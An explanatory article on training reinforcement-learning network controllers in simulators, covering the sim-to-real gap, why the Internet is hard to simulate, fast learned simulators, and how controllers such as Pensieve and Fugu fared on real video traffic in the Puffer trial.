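# Simulators for training network controllers: what they leave out and how to tell whether it matters

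## What is a learned network controller, and why is it trained in a simulator?

A network controller is a program that repeatedly observes a network system and chooses an action, such as how fast to send data, which video quality to fetch, or which server should take the next request. Engineers traditionally write the rule behind these choices, called the policy, by hand. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program instead develops the policy by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for the results, and shifting towards the actions that score well. This training usually happens in a simulator, a program that models how the network would respond. No simulator models all of a real network, and a policy can come to depend on the parts that its simulator gets wrong or leaves out. Developers want to know before release which omissions are harmless and which will ruin the controller.

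### The control loop

Mao (2020), in *Network System Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop in its standard form. At step $t$ the controller observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The system moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the result. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

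where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a real network the controller gets only an observation, a partial view of the state. A sender cannot look into the queue of a distant router.

The policy is often a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which outputs a probability for each action. The simplest training method that Mao describes, REINFORCE, runs the current policy, records the discounted reward $v_t$ that followed each action, and then updates

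$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t, a_t)\, v_t .$$

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The recorded reward $v_t$ and the learning rate $\alpha$ set the size of the step, so actions that preceded high rewards become more probable. The update ignores why an action did well, so it reinforces an action that scores highly because of a simulator error just as much as one that scores highly because it is a good choice.

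### Three controllers

Adaptive bitrate selection (ABR) is the choice of video quality during streaming. The service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. The player keeps a buffer of downloaded video. A higher bitrate makes the picture sharper but the download longer, and if the buffer runs out before the download finishes, playback stalls.

Congestion control sets how fast a sender puts data onto a shared path. The sender has no direct information about the path's capacity or the other traffic on it. Sending too fast builds up a queue at the slowest link, which adds delay and eventually causes packet loss, while sending too slowly wastes capacity.

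A load balancer assigns incoming requests to servers. A common rule is to send each request to the server with the shortest queue, but a balancer that exploits the pattern of the workload can do better, for instance by reserving some servers for small requests.

In 2019 Mao, Negi and colleagues, in *Park*, wrote all three down as RL problems:

| | Observation | Action | Reward | Time between decisions |
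|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABR | Past throughput, buffer level, portion of the video still to play | Bitrate of the next chunk | Weighted sum of bitrate (plus) and stall time (minus) | About 3 seconds |
| Congestion control | Throughput, delay, packet loss | Congestion window (a cap on packets in flight) and pacing rate (how quickly packets leave) | log(throughput) − ½ log(delay) − log(lost packets) | About 10 milliseconds |
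| Load balancing | Size of the incoming job, queue at each server | Server for this job | Penalty for the time that unfinished jobs have spent in the system | One job arrival to the next |

### Why not learn from logs, or from live users?

An image classifier can learn from a fixed set of labelled pictures because its output doesn't affect the labels. A bitrate controller has no such labels, and a log of past sessions contains only the outcomes of the bitrates that an earlier controller chose. Each choice also affects the next one, because downloading a large chunk drains the buffer and leaves less video in reserve when the controller chooses again. RL therefore usually needs an environment that accepts any action, including one that nobody took in that situation, and returns the next observation and reward.

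Offline RL methods learn from logs alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RL for mobile networks, identifies their main technical risk as distributional shift, in which the learned policy may favour actions for which the log holds little or no evidence.

A live network responds to every action with perfect realism, but slowly. A real video player needs about three seconds for each decision, while Mao and colleagues put a simulated step at about a millisecond. They estimate that training a single agent on real video downloads, with the same method as in simulation, would take more than ten years. Their published learning curve runs to about ten million decisions, which would take about a year at three seconds each, so the estimate seems to count more experience than the curve shows, but even a year is impractical. Li, Thomas and colleagues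 (2022), in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks*, add that developers also have to search over learning rates and network architectures, which multiplies the millions of interactions needed for training.

Training on a live network also puts users at risk, because a learner has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and early in training most of them are bad. In *Emulation vs Simulation*, a study of congestion control over satellite links, Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues (2026) found that RL agents tend to favour very large congestion windows at first, because a larger window brings immediate reward, and so flood the path with packets. On a shared link, that would also disrupt everyone else's traffic. Researchers have trained controllers directly on small physical testbeds, but in production mobile networks, according to Lu and colleagues, unconstrained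 exploration can disrupt service or breach the operator's contractual guarantees. A simulator removes both obstacles. Developers can reset it after a failure, run many copies in parallel, and stage rare conditions.

### How computer systems differ from games

The best-known early successes of RL came in games, where the simulator problem hardly arises. A program that learns Go, for example, trains in the same game it will later play. Mao and colleagues built Park, a common interface to 12 problems from computer systems, seven of which use real systems and five of which use simulators. They published it with a list of reasons why off-the-shelf RL struggles on such problems.

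- Large regions of the action space give the learner nothing to go on. On a link of fixed capacity, every sending rate above that capacity fills the queue and earns the same poor reward. The controller must send slowly for several steps in a row before the queue drains and the reward improves, and random trial rarely produces such a run. Performance improved markedly once the researchers confined the controller to between 0.2 and 2 times the average output of TCP Vegas, a hand-written algorithm.
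- Actions can be very numerous, or change in number. A switch with 32 ports has 32! ways to match inputs to outputs, about 10³⁵, and a job scheduler gains new options whenever a job arrives.
- Luck can swamp the effect of an action. If a load balancer makes the same choice in the same state twice, and a burst of large jobs follows once and a trickle of small ones the other time, the rewards differ enormously for reasons unrelated to the choice.
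- The service never ends. A game has a final score to learn from. A load balancer runs indefinitely, and one large job on a slow server can delay small jobs that arrive much later.
- Simulators differ from the systems they model, real interaction is slow, and live training can degrade the service.
- Operators already have simple rules that they understand and can debug, which is harder to do with a neural network.

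Their load balancer is an example of a policy that performs poorly when conditions change. They trained it on a workload with two typical job sizes, and it learned to keep one server free for small jobs, which was sensible for that workload. When the mix of job sizes changed, the reserved server sat idle and total throughput fell. The simulator's queueing rules were correct, but the workload had changed. An agent trained on a different distribution of job sizes performed better after the change.

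In Park's benchmark, RL beat the established methods on several of the 12 problems, mostly those where researchers had already developed specialised learning techniques, but it was not consistently robust on many others. Much of the list is about the difficulties of learning algorithms. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 25 specialists in RL for defending computer networks. They think that turning the real problem into a good RL task is a bigger obstacle in their field than the algorithms.

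### Simulators and emulators

A packet-level simulator follows individual packets. It keeps a list of future events, such as a packet reaching a router or a timer expiring. It processes the earliest event, adds any events that result, and moves its clock to the next. ns-3 and OMNeT++ are widely used packet-level simulators. Developers can read any variable at the exact simulated moment it changes, and they can repeat a run exactly by using the same random seed. However, these simulators don't run the production software. They have their own implementations of TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, and Valentine and colleagues found that these lag behind the one in the Linux kernel. The simulated clock also stops while an RL agent computes its action, so the computation takes no simulated time.

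A flow-level simulator treats each transfer as a fluid with a rate. Whenever a transfer starts or ends, the simulator recalculates how the active transfers share each link, typically by a fairness rule, and then jumps to the next start or end. It therefore simulates a one-gigabyte download with a handful of calculations instead of processing events for about 700,000 packets. It leaves out individual packet losses, short-lived queues and the period in which a sender is still finding its rate. These omissions may be acceptable in a study of where to place servers, but they rule out most training of congestion controllers, whose observations are mostly delay and loss.

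Trace-driven simulation models one component and replays a recording, called a trace, in place of everything else. Mao trained the video controller Pensieve this way. Suppose the controller picks a bitrate of 3 megabits per second for a four-second chunk, so the chunk holds 12 megabits. The trace gives a throughput of 2 megabits per second at that point, so the download takes six seconds. If the buffer held five seconds of video, the simulator records a one-second stall, adds the new chunk, and continues with a buffer of four seconds. This takes so little computation that Pensieve could go through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes. *ReForge* (2026) describes a version that steps a batch of sessions at once on a graphics processor. The simulator leaves out whatever produced the trace, so it has to assume that the recording would have been the same under a different controller, which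 is called the exogenous trace assumption.

Simulators for load balancers usually work at the level of requests, with an event for each arrival and each completion. They can also include real components. The simulator in *DLB* (2026), built for a system that distributes AI inference requests, runs the balancer's production C++ code, so the balancer measures and routes by the same logic as in service. A random process with a varying rate generates the requests, and the server groups are simulated.

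An emulator runs real protocol software over artificial network conditions. Valentine and colleagues used Mininet, which sets up every node of a small network inside one Linux machine. The kernel's traffic tools add delay, drop packets and limit bandwidth. This setup includes details of the transport software that the packet-level simulator lacks, but it runs in real time, two runs of the same experiment never match exactly, and it covers only one or a few paths, whereas a simulator can cover a whole satellite constellation. The experimenter must still invent the conditions on those paths or replay them from a recording. Valentine and colleagues consider it natural to train in simulation and evaluate under emulation, provided that developers first bring the major discrepancies between the two under control.

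A learned simulator replaces hand-written rules with a statistical model fitted to recorded data. Given recent observations and an action, it predicts the next observation. It can reproduce effects that nobody thought to program, but it has no basis for predicting effects that are absent from the recordings. It also has to extrapolate when given an action that the recorded controllers seldom took in similar conditions.

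Physical testbeds go a step further than emulators by using real machines. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on an RL load balancer that ran in an event-based simulator and on real machines, with two balancers and seven web servers in one setup. The simulator allowed a comparison with an ideal balancer that observes everything in the system, which nobody could build on the real machines.

### The sim-to-real gap

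Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as its score in the simulator minus its score in the real environment, with the same metric on both sides. With expected total reward as the metric, this is

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

A positive gap means that the policy performed better in the simulator than in the real environment. The gap depends on both the policy and the simulator, so the same simulator can be accurate for a cautious controller and badly wrong for an aggressive one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this difference in performance from the "reality gap", which is the difference between the two environments. It points out that nobody can replicate the real environment exactly or needs to, since a policy can be robust to the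 differences.

Some writers use the same term for another quantity. Lu and colleagues compare how the best policy for the simulator and the best policy for the real system perform in the real system. Suppose the simulator's best policy scores 100 in simulation and 80 in reality, where the best possible policy would score 85. The gap is 20 by the definition above and 5 by theirs. A developer can use the first figure to judge how far to distrust the simulator's forecast, and the second to judge how much performance was lost by training in the simulator. The best real policy is generally unknown, so they estimate their version of the gap against the strongest controller available.

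A gap can come from the modelled system or from the modelled task. Hicks and colleagues call the first the "virtualisation gap", where the real network, machines and users behave differently from the simulated ones. Their "modelling gap" covers how developers turned the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the sources into observation, action, transition and reward. Only transition, which is how the state changes after an action, is clearly about the system.

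The distinction matters because a more detailed simulator corrects only how the system is modeled, not what the controller observes. Park's load balancer observes the exact size of each incoming job, but a real balancer often cannot know how much work a request will bring. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) trains an RL scheduler for GPU clusters with the true running time of every job, then evaluates it with only the users' estimates. The scheduler still performed well, but its developers knew to test for this mismatch.

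Errors in the reward are harder to notice, because $G(\pi)$ uses the reward. If the formula for a video controller penalizes stalls too little, the policy will let video stall too often, and equally often in the simulator and the real player, so the gap between the two scores will be zero. To find the error, developers have to measure something outside the formula, such as how long people keep watching.

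## Why is the Internet so hard to simulate?

Simulating a single link between two computers is fairly easy. To simulate the Internet, a developer has to decide which links, software and competing traffic to include, and no choice is representative. Paxson and Floyd argued in *Why We Don't Know How to Simulate the Internet* (1997) that no single set of simulations can prove that a protocol performs well on the Internet. They extended the argument with more data in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet* (2001). They accepted simulation as a research tool, and Floyd used it in much of her own work, but they wanted researchers to stop claiming too much for it.

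### Variety, size and change

The Internet Protocol (IP) lets networks exchange packets whatever technology they use and whoever runs them. Floyd and Paxson point out that this provides uniform connectivity but not uniform behaviour. In 2001, Internet links ranged from modems to optical fibres millions of times faster. A geostationary satellite adds hundreds of milliseconds of delay. A low-orbit satellite adds less, but the amount changes as it crosses the sky. Routes can change within seconds, and the route from one computer to another often differs from the route back. Software also varies. TCP is nominally one protocol, but by 2001 researchers could distinguish more than 400 implementations and versions by their quirks.

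The Internet's size makes its variety hard to ignore, because events that are rare on any one path happen somewhere all the time. The Internet had about 100 million computers at the end of 2000, so if only one in 10,000 behaved oddly, 10,000 computers did.

The Internet also changes quickly, even in properties that seem stable. At one laboratory, the median size of a file-transfer connection was 4,500 bytes in October 1992, measured over 60,000 connections, and 2,100 bytes five months later. Between 1998 and 2000 it went from 10,900 bytes to 5,600, back to 10,900, up to 62,000 and down to about 10,000. Web traffic at the same laboratory was negligible until late 1992 and then doubled every seven or eight weeks for two years.

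Research can become obsolete for the same reason. Reno, the dominant version of TCP in the late 1990s, performed poorly when the network dropped several packets from the same window. Several papers proposed router mechanisms to compensate. But newer versions of TCP began to replace Reno, and Floyd and Paxson expected Reno to stop mattering before anyone could deploy the mechanisms.

### Traffic that adapts to the network

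Floyd and Paxson explain why replaying recorded traffic in a simulator fails to capture all this variety. Most senders use congestion control, so they slow down when any part of the path is congested. The packet timings in a recording therefore depend on the conditions at the time, which are hard to work out from the recording. For example, a connection may send slowly over a fast, empty link because of a bottleneck several networks away. If a developer replays its packets in a simulation without that bottleneck, they still arrive slowly. The results look plausible, so the developer may not notice that they are wrong.

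Their alternative is to record what the application wanted to send, such as a two-megabyte file, and have a simulated transport protocol determine when each packet leaves. This works when the network doesn't affect the request itself, but less well when people give up on a slow connection or when congestion changes how many bytes an adaptive video player requests.

### Invariants and parameter exploration

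Floyd and Paxson offer two remedies. The first is to look for invariants, meaning properties that measurements have confirmed across a very wide range of environments. They distrust invariants that rest on theory alone, because measurements have overturned so many of them. Their candidates include:

- **Daily rhythm.** Activity rises from eight or nine in the morning, dips at lunch, peaks in mid-afternoon and often rises again in the evening.
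- **Session arrivals.** People start sessions independently of each other, so a Poisson process fits well if its rate can change every hour. It does not fit the individual connections within a session.
- **Connection sizes.** The logarithm of the size roughly follows a bell curve, except among the largest connections.
- **Heavy tails.** Extremely large values are much more common than a bell curve would predict.
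- **Self-similarity.** Traffic stays bursty over timescales from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of minutes.
- **Typing.** The packets produced by someone typing in a remote session follow the same distribution at different sites.
- **Geography.** New York is 5,850 km from Paris, and light needs about 20 milliseconds to cover that distance, so no technology will bring the round trip much below 40.

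The second remedy is to explore the remaining parameters, usually by changing one at a time across several orders of magnitude. The level of congestion matters most. One day while Floyd and Paxson were writing their paper, a public index showed 33% packet loss on the path to one North American router and none on the paths to the others. They also warn that even if changing a parameter has no effect, it might have had one with different values for the fixed parameters.

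"Difficulties in Simulating the Internet" argues that simulations are good for understanding how a network behaves, but risky when people take the numbers at face value, for example that protocol A performs 23% better than protocol B. It accepts such comparisons when the environment is well defined and the simulator has been carefully verified. RL training depends heavily on those conditions being met, because every update treats the simulator's reward as accurate.

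### Heavy tails and misleading averages

The heavy-tailed distribution that Paxson and Floyd have in mind is the Pareto distribution. The probability that a transfer is larger than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge x_{\min}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ makes very large transfers more common. Paxson and Floyd call the tail heavy if $\alpha < 2$, which makes the variance infinite. They concede that nobody can verify infinite variance with finite data, and real files have a maximum size, but the formula describes the measurements well over a wide range.

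Suppose $\alpha = 1.2$ and the smallest transfer is 10 kilobytes. The median transfer is about 18 kilobytes and the mean is 60 kilobytes. The largest 0.1% of transfers, all above 3.2 megabytes, carry 32% of the bytes. A developer who measures 100 transfers has a 90% chance of seeing none of these, and in that case the expected average is about 41 kilobytes, a third below the true mean. If the sample includes one, that transfer alone adds at least 32 kilobytes to the average.

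Collecting more data reduces the error only slowly. For ordinary distributions, the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so four times the data halves the error. For a Pareto distribution with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, it shrinks as $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1.2$ that is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times the data.

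*Simulation is Crucial* (Floyd, 2001) uses the common names "mice" for small transfers and "elephants" for large ones. Most transfers are mice, but most packets belong to elephants. A simulator fitted to a short recording will probably have too few elephants, so its queues will be shorter than the real ones. Load balancers have the same problem, since the processor time programs use is also heavy-tailed. A balancer trained on a short log may never encounter a job that blocks a server for minutes.

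Heavy tails also help to explain self-similarity. Paxson and Floyd describe a promising model in which each source alternates between sending and silence, for periods with heavy-tailed lengths. If packets arrived independently, averaging the traffic over windows 100 times longer would cut its fluctuations to a tenth. In self-similar traffic with a Hurst parameter of 0.8, the fluctuations fall only to about 40%. The Hurst parameter measures persistence and runs from 0.5, for independent arrivals, to 1. Long bursts in self-similar traffic can overflow a buffer that would easily absorb short ones. How much this matters on backbone links, where thousands of connections mix, was still an open question in 2001.

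### The cost of following every packet

Even a developer who knew all the parameters would have to pay for the computation. A full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes is 12,000 bits, so a busy 10 Gbit/s link carries

$$\frac{10^{10}}{12{,}000} \approx 833{,}000 \text{ packets per second.}$$

A packet-level simulator needs at least two events for each packet on each link, one when the sender finishes transmitting and one when the packet arrives. Simulating one second of traffic on one link therefore takes about 1.7 million events.

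In a large data centre, a packet between distant servers typically crosses six links, going up through a rack switch and a cluster switch to a core switch and back down. A server sending at 10 Gbit/s for one second therefore generates about 10 million events. The largest network simulated in *m4* (Li, Zabreyko and colleagues, 2025) had 49,152 servers with links of that speed. If all of them sent at full speed across the core, one second of traffic would generate about 490 billion events, and a simulator that processed a million events per second would need almost six days. Real networks are rarely full, so this is an upper limit for data packets, but it leaves out acknowledgements, timers and retransmissions.

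In *MimicNet*, Zhang, Ng and colleagues (2021) ran a full packet-level simulation of 1,024 servers, and 20 seconds of simulated time took almost 12 days. Their links ran at only 100 Mbit/s, because simulating faster links and a larger network would have taken years. Splitting the network across more processors did not reliably help. The parts have to keep their clocks consistent as packets pass between them, and in a densely connected data centre this often made the simulation slower.

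Simulating a smaller network instead can give misleading results. Zhang and colleagues found an example with DCTCP, a version of TCP for data centres in which switches mark packets once the queue exceeds a threshold. With two clusters of servers, a threshold of 60 packets gave the best completion times. With 32 clusters, the best threshold was 20, and 60 was among the worst they tried.

### What faster simulators drop and recover

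Flow-level simulators need less computation because they leave out queues and retransmissions, but this means they miss the time packets spend waiting at switches. In a network like the one that Li and colleagues use, with 10 Gbit/s links and one microsecond of propagation delay per link, a single-packet request takes about 13 microseconds to cross six empty links. If one switch on the way has a full 100-kilobyte buffer, the packet waits another 80 microseconds and takes about seven times as long.

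Li and colleagues compared a flow-level simulator, flowSim, with the packet-level simulator ns-3 on 20,000 transfers. They measured each transfer's slowdown, which is its completion time divided by the time it would take on an empty network. flowSim was 745 to 2,295 times faster than ns-3, with an average error of 11% to 21%. The error was larger for the transfers with the highest slowdowns. In the most heavily loaded scenario, the 99th-percentile slowdown was 7.8 in ns-3 and 3.9 in flowSim.

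m4 is a learned simulator that keeps the flow-level structure and replaces its fixed rules with neural networks. It stores a list of numbers for every active transfer and every link. Whenever a transfer starts or ends, one network updates the affected lists for the time that has passed, and another updates them for the competition between transfers that share links. A further network then predicts when each transfer will finish. Li and colleagues trained m4 on 4,000 small ns-3 simulations, and they also made it predict queue lengths and the remaining size of each transfer, because completion times alone gave it too little to learn from.

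MimicNet works at the packet level. It first simulates two clusters in full and trains a neural network to predict whether a cluster will drop each packet that enters it, how long it will delay the packet and how it will change the header. It then simulates one cluster in detail and uses copies of the trained neural network for all the others. Because drops are rare, a neural network trained in the standard way could be right almost every time by predicting no drop. It predicted a drop rate of only 0.01%, compared with 0.3% in the two-cluster simulation. Giving drops more weight during training brought the predicted rate much closer to the simulated one.

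| | Test | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowSim | 6,144 servers, three workloads | 9% to 22% (average per transfer) | About 1 minute, against 3.3 to 3.6 hours for ns-3 |
| m4 | Same | 4% to 5% (average per transfer) | About 2 minutes |
| MimicNet | 1,024 servers, 20 simulated seconds | 2% to 3% (99th percentile of completion time, throughput and round-trip time) | 25 minutes, or 8.6 hours with training, against almost 12 days for full simulation |

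Both learned systems recover much of the lost accuracy, but that accuracy is measured against another simulator. If ns-3 models a mechanism wrongly, m4 learns the mistake. m4 simulated a second of traffic on the 49,152-server network in 24 minutes, but Li and colleagues do not report its accuracy at that size.

The restrictions matter more for RL. m4 receives the congestion control protocol as a label from a fixed list of three, so it cannot predict how a new protocol will behave, and a congestion controller in training is always new. m4 also fixes the path of each transfer at the start. MimicNet accepts new protocols, but Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for each one. As a policy changed during training, its traffic would gradually stop matching the traffic used to train the models that simulate its neighbours, and retraining them takes hours. MimicNet also assumes a regular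 tree of switches with no failures, and congestion mostly near the receiver. These tools seem better suited to evaluating a finished controller, or to training one that makes other decisions, such as where to place jobs.

### Simulators compared with real clusters

Two large companies have compared their simulators with real machines. Both simulate the clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that train large language models.

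*SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator used at Alibaba. It runs the actual training software on one machine, configured as if it belonged to a large cluster, and records the computations and transfers that the software requests. It takes the computation times from measurements on real GPUs and simulates the transfers packet by packet. On clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs, the simulated time for a training step was within 4% of the real one, and the average deviation across all tests was 1.9%. An early version needed more than 24 hours to simulate a step that took two seconds on 128 real GPUs. Running the simulator on many threads, with the shared data reorganised so that threads didn't have to wait for each other, made it 23 times faster, but at that rate the same step would still take about an hour.

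Meta's simulator, Arcadia, can run in packet mode or in the less detailed flow mode. Wang, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling AI Network Cross-Layer Design and Operations with Arcadia*, compared it with three months of production training jobs. The average error was about 5% in packet mode and 10% in flow mode. Packet mode ran up to 59 times faster than an older simulator in use at Meta, but simulating every step of every job was still too slow. Arcadia therefore simulates a few steps and assumes the jobs continue at the same speed until one starts or finishes.

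Arcadia's accuracy also depends on constants, such as the processing delay in a switch, that engineers adjust until the simulated transfer times match those measured in production. The 5% error therefore doesn't show how well Arcadia would predict a design that nobody has built. For long-term design questions, Wang and colleagues at Meta care more about whether Arcadia ranks the options correctly.

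These clusters are also unusually easy to simulate. A training job repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, and much of its traffic consists of large messages, whose transfer time depends mainly on bandwidth. Both teams found larger errors for small messages, where delays in software and network cards make up more of the transfer time.

A company's own network is easier to simulate than the Internet, mainly because the company can inspect it. Meta, for example, knows the layout of its network, chooses the scheduler, logs the transfers and can profile its servers. A video service on the public Internet sees little beyond its own end of each path. Other companies decide how long the queues are, which customers to slow down and how to route packets, including inside satellite networks, and they don't have to disclose these decisions.

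### Which difficulties has computing power eased?

Faster computers have helped most with exploring parameters. Separate simulations don't need to communicate, so a thousand machines can test a thousand scenarios at once. The choice of scenarios still matters, because ten parameters with five values each give almost ten million combinations.

Researchers have made some progress on the problem of size. In 2001 Floyd wrote that nobody could simulate a network as large as the Internet, or interpret the results if they could. Simulators can now approximate data centres with tens of thousands of servers, but the Internet already had 100 million computers when she wrote.

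Simulators have also partly solved the problem of background traffic. Floyd and Paxson wanted a compact model of thousands of connections that would react to packet loss as real ones do, but this was beyond the state of the art at the time. m4 comes closer by updating every transfer when conditions change, at least for the protocols it supports. MimicNet uses a statistical model to generate the traffic between its unobserved clusters and discards the predicted outcome, so this traffic doesn't slow down when packets are lost.

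A developer cannot discover another operator's policies through computing power alone. The developer can simulate a thousand guesses about a hidden queue, but needs measurements to find out which is right, and several guesses may fit those measurements equally well.

A faster simulator also cannot predict how the Internet will change. Floyd and Paxson listed developments that might reshape traffic, including wireless access, content distribution networks and native multicast, in which routers copy one stream to many receivers. The first two became central to the Internet, but multicast never spread widely, and a faster simulator in 2001 would not have shown which to expect. Even inside Meta, when engineers stopped calibrating Arcadia, its accuracy on one model fell by about 3% in four months. They could correct it using their own production logs, but developers who simulate the public Internet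 have no such record of other operators' changes.

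## What happened when controllers trained in simulators met real traffic?

Some controllers trained in simulators have done well on real traffic, and others have done worse than much simpler rules. Their scores in simulators and emulators poorly predicted which would do well. Most of the evidence comes from video streaming, where researchers have tested competing controllers on many thousands of real viewers.

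### Pensieve's early results

The record begins with Pensieve, the video controller that learned by RL in a trace-driven simulator. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, scored each video of $N$ chunks with a formula for quality of experience (QoE), which also served as the reward:

$$\text{QoE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} q(R_n) - \mu \sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \left| q(R_{n+1}) - q(R_n) \right|$$

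Here $R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk $n$, $q$ converts bitrate into quality, and $T_n$ is the stall time while the chunk downloads. The last term penalizes changes in quality. In the simplest version, $q$ is the bitrate in megabits per second and $\mu$ is 4.3. The test video's highest bitrate was also 4.3 Mbit/s, so a one-second stall cancelled the reward for one chunk at top quality.

The traces came from a public Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dataset of American home broadband lines and from phones on a Norwegian 3G network. Mao and colleagues kept only traces that averaged less than 6 Mbit/s, because on a faster line a controller can always choose the highest bitrate. They trained Pensieve on 80% of the traces and tested it by replaying the other 20% in an emulator, where a real Chrome browser downloaded a 193-second video.

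Pensieve's competitors included two kinds of hand-written controller that appear in nearly all the later tests. Buffer-based control uses only the amount of video the player has in reserve, and picks a higher bitrate when that buffer is fuller. Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts throughput and plans the next few chunks to maximize QoE. A cautious version, RobustMPC, lowers the forecast when recent forecasts have been wrong.

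Pensieve's average QoE was 12% to 25% higher than the best competitor's. It was also within 10% to 14% of what an imaginary controller that knows all future throughput would score, which seemed to leave little room for improvement.

Mao and colleagues knew that their simulator was imperfect, but they argued that Pensieve could still learn a very good policy if it trained on a wide enough variety of network conditions. As evidence, they showed that a version trained only on invented traces scored within 11% of the version trained on real traces when tested in the emulator. They also tried Pensieve on a cellular network, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a connection between Shanghai and Boston, and it beat both competitors they ran there. However, each controller played the short video only ten times on each network, or about 1.6 hours in total. The researchers had also adjusted the server to match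 the simulator by switching off a TCP feature that slows a connection down after a pause.

### The Puffer trial

A much larger test followed in 2019. For *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues set up a website called Puffer that streamed six broadcast television channels to viewers across the United States from one server at Stanford University. The server assigned each session to a controller at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main experiment ran for about eight months and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

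Yan and colleagues used Puffer to test buffer-based control (BBA), MPC, RobustMPC, Pensieve and a new controller called Fugu. Fugu plans ahead as MPC does, but uses a neural network to predict how long each possible chunk would take to download. They trained this network by supervised learning, fitting it to recorded examples from Puffer's own sessions in which the download time was known. They measured picture quality with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the compressed picture with the original.

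| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Mean SSIM (higher is better) | Change in SSIM between chunks | Mean time on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans with a forecast learned from Puffer data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC | Plans with a simple forecast | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB | 30.8 min |
| BBA | Looks at the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB | 32.1 min |
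| Pensieve | RL policy trained in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB | 31.6 min |
| RobustMPC | Plans with a cautious forecast | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB | 31.0 min |

Pensieve had clearly lower picture quality than BBA. It stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error (13% to 21% of each controller's stall ratio). Fugu was the only controller that consistently beat BBA on both stalls and quality. Its viewers also stayed 5% to 9% longer on average. That whole difference came from sessions of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand it.

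A careless installation of Pensieve seems unlikely to explain the result. Yan and colleagues used the published code and asked its developers how to run it on live television. Following the developers' advice, they trained six versions, tried them on real networks and kept the best. They also removed the code's assumption that each video would end.

The mix of connections on Puffer was very different from the one in Pensieve's original tests. Pensieve was trained on traces that all averaged less than 6 Mbit/s. On Puffer, paths that slow accounted for only 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls.

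### The same controllers in an emulator

To find out why their results differed from Pensieve's, Yan and colleagues built an emulator like the one in the original tests. Real Chrome browsers connected to a local copy of the Puffer server through an artificial link with a 40-millisecond delay and a capacity that followed the FCC traces. Each controller played a ten-minute clip repeatedly over more than 15 hours of traces.

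In the emulator, Pensieve stalled the least and MPC delivered the best picture quality. Nearly every controller offered a reasonable trade-off between fewer stalls and better quality. On real traffic, however, RobustMPC stalled less than Pensieve, and BBA matched or beat both Pensieve and MPC. The server software and the controllers were the same in both settings, so the difference must come mainly from the network paths, the videos and the viewers' behaviour.

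Yan and colleagues then trained a version of Fugu on data from the emulator and ran it on Puffer between January and April 2019. They call its performance "horrible" compared with the normal Fugu and with every other controller in the trial. This is the cleanest comparison on record, because the two versions of Fugu differed only in their training data. Fugu doesn't use RL and the emulator ran real transport software, so neither unstable RL training nor a crude imitation of TCP can explain the failure.

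It is still unclear which omission caused the poor performance, because nobody added the missing details to the emulator one at a time to test their effects. One plausible cause is the choice of traces. The FCC traces have a markedly different distribution of throughput from Puffer's sessions, so the training data differed in network speeds as well as in realism. Another plausible cause is the fixed delay. Fugu's neural network takes the round-trip time as an input, and on the real Internet this varies between paths and indicates congestion. A model trained only on links with the same basic delay has little chance to learn what the variation means.

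Emulators are still a common last check. *ReForge*, which uses language models to revise bitrate rules, gets its main results from a simulator. It then reports a test of a browser-based player, unmodified except for its bitrate rule, over an emulated link without added latency or packet loss. This test can reveal mistakes in how the simulator models the player, such as its buffer and stalls, but not problems that arise from delay, loss or competing traffic on real paths.

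### Why did Pensieve lose?

The difference between the FCC traces and Puffer's connections was an obvious possible explanation for Pensieve's poor performance. In response to reviewers, Yan and colleagues trained a new Pensieve in its simulator on throughput traces from randomly chosen Puffer sessions. They compared it with the original Pensieve, BBA and Fugu on 3.8 years of video streamed over a month in early 2020. The new version did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

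So the wrong traces explain at most part of the problem. Even the right traces leave out how delay varies and how throughput depends on chunk size. They also reflect the choices of the controllers running when they were recorded, and this bias can mislead a new controller. But the experiment doesn't prove that these omissions caused the remaining loss, because Pensieve had other disadvantages.

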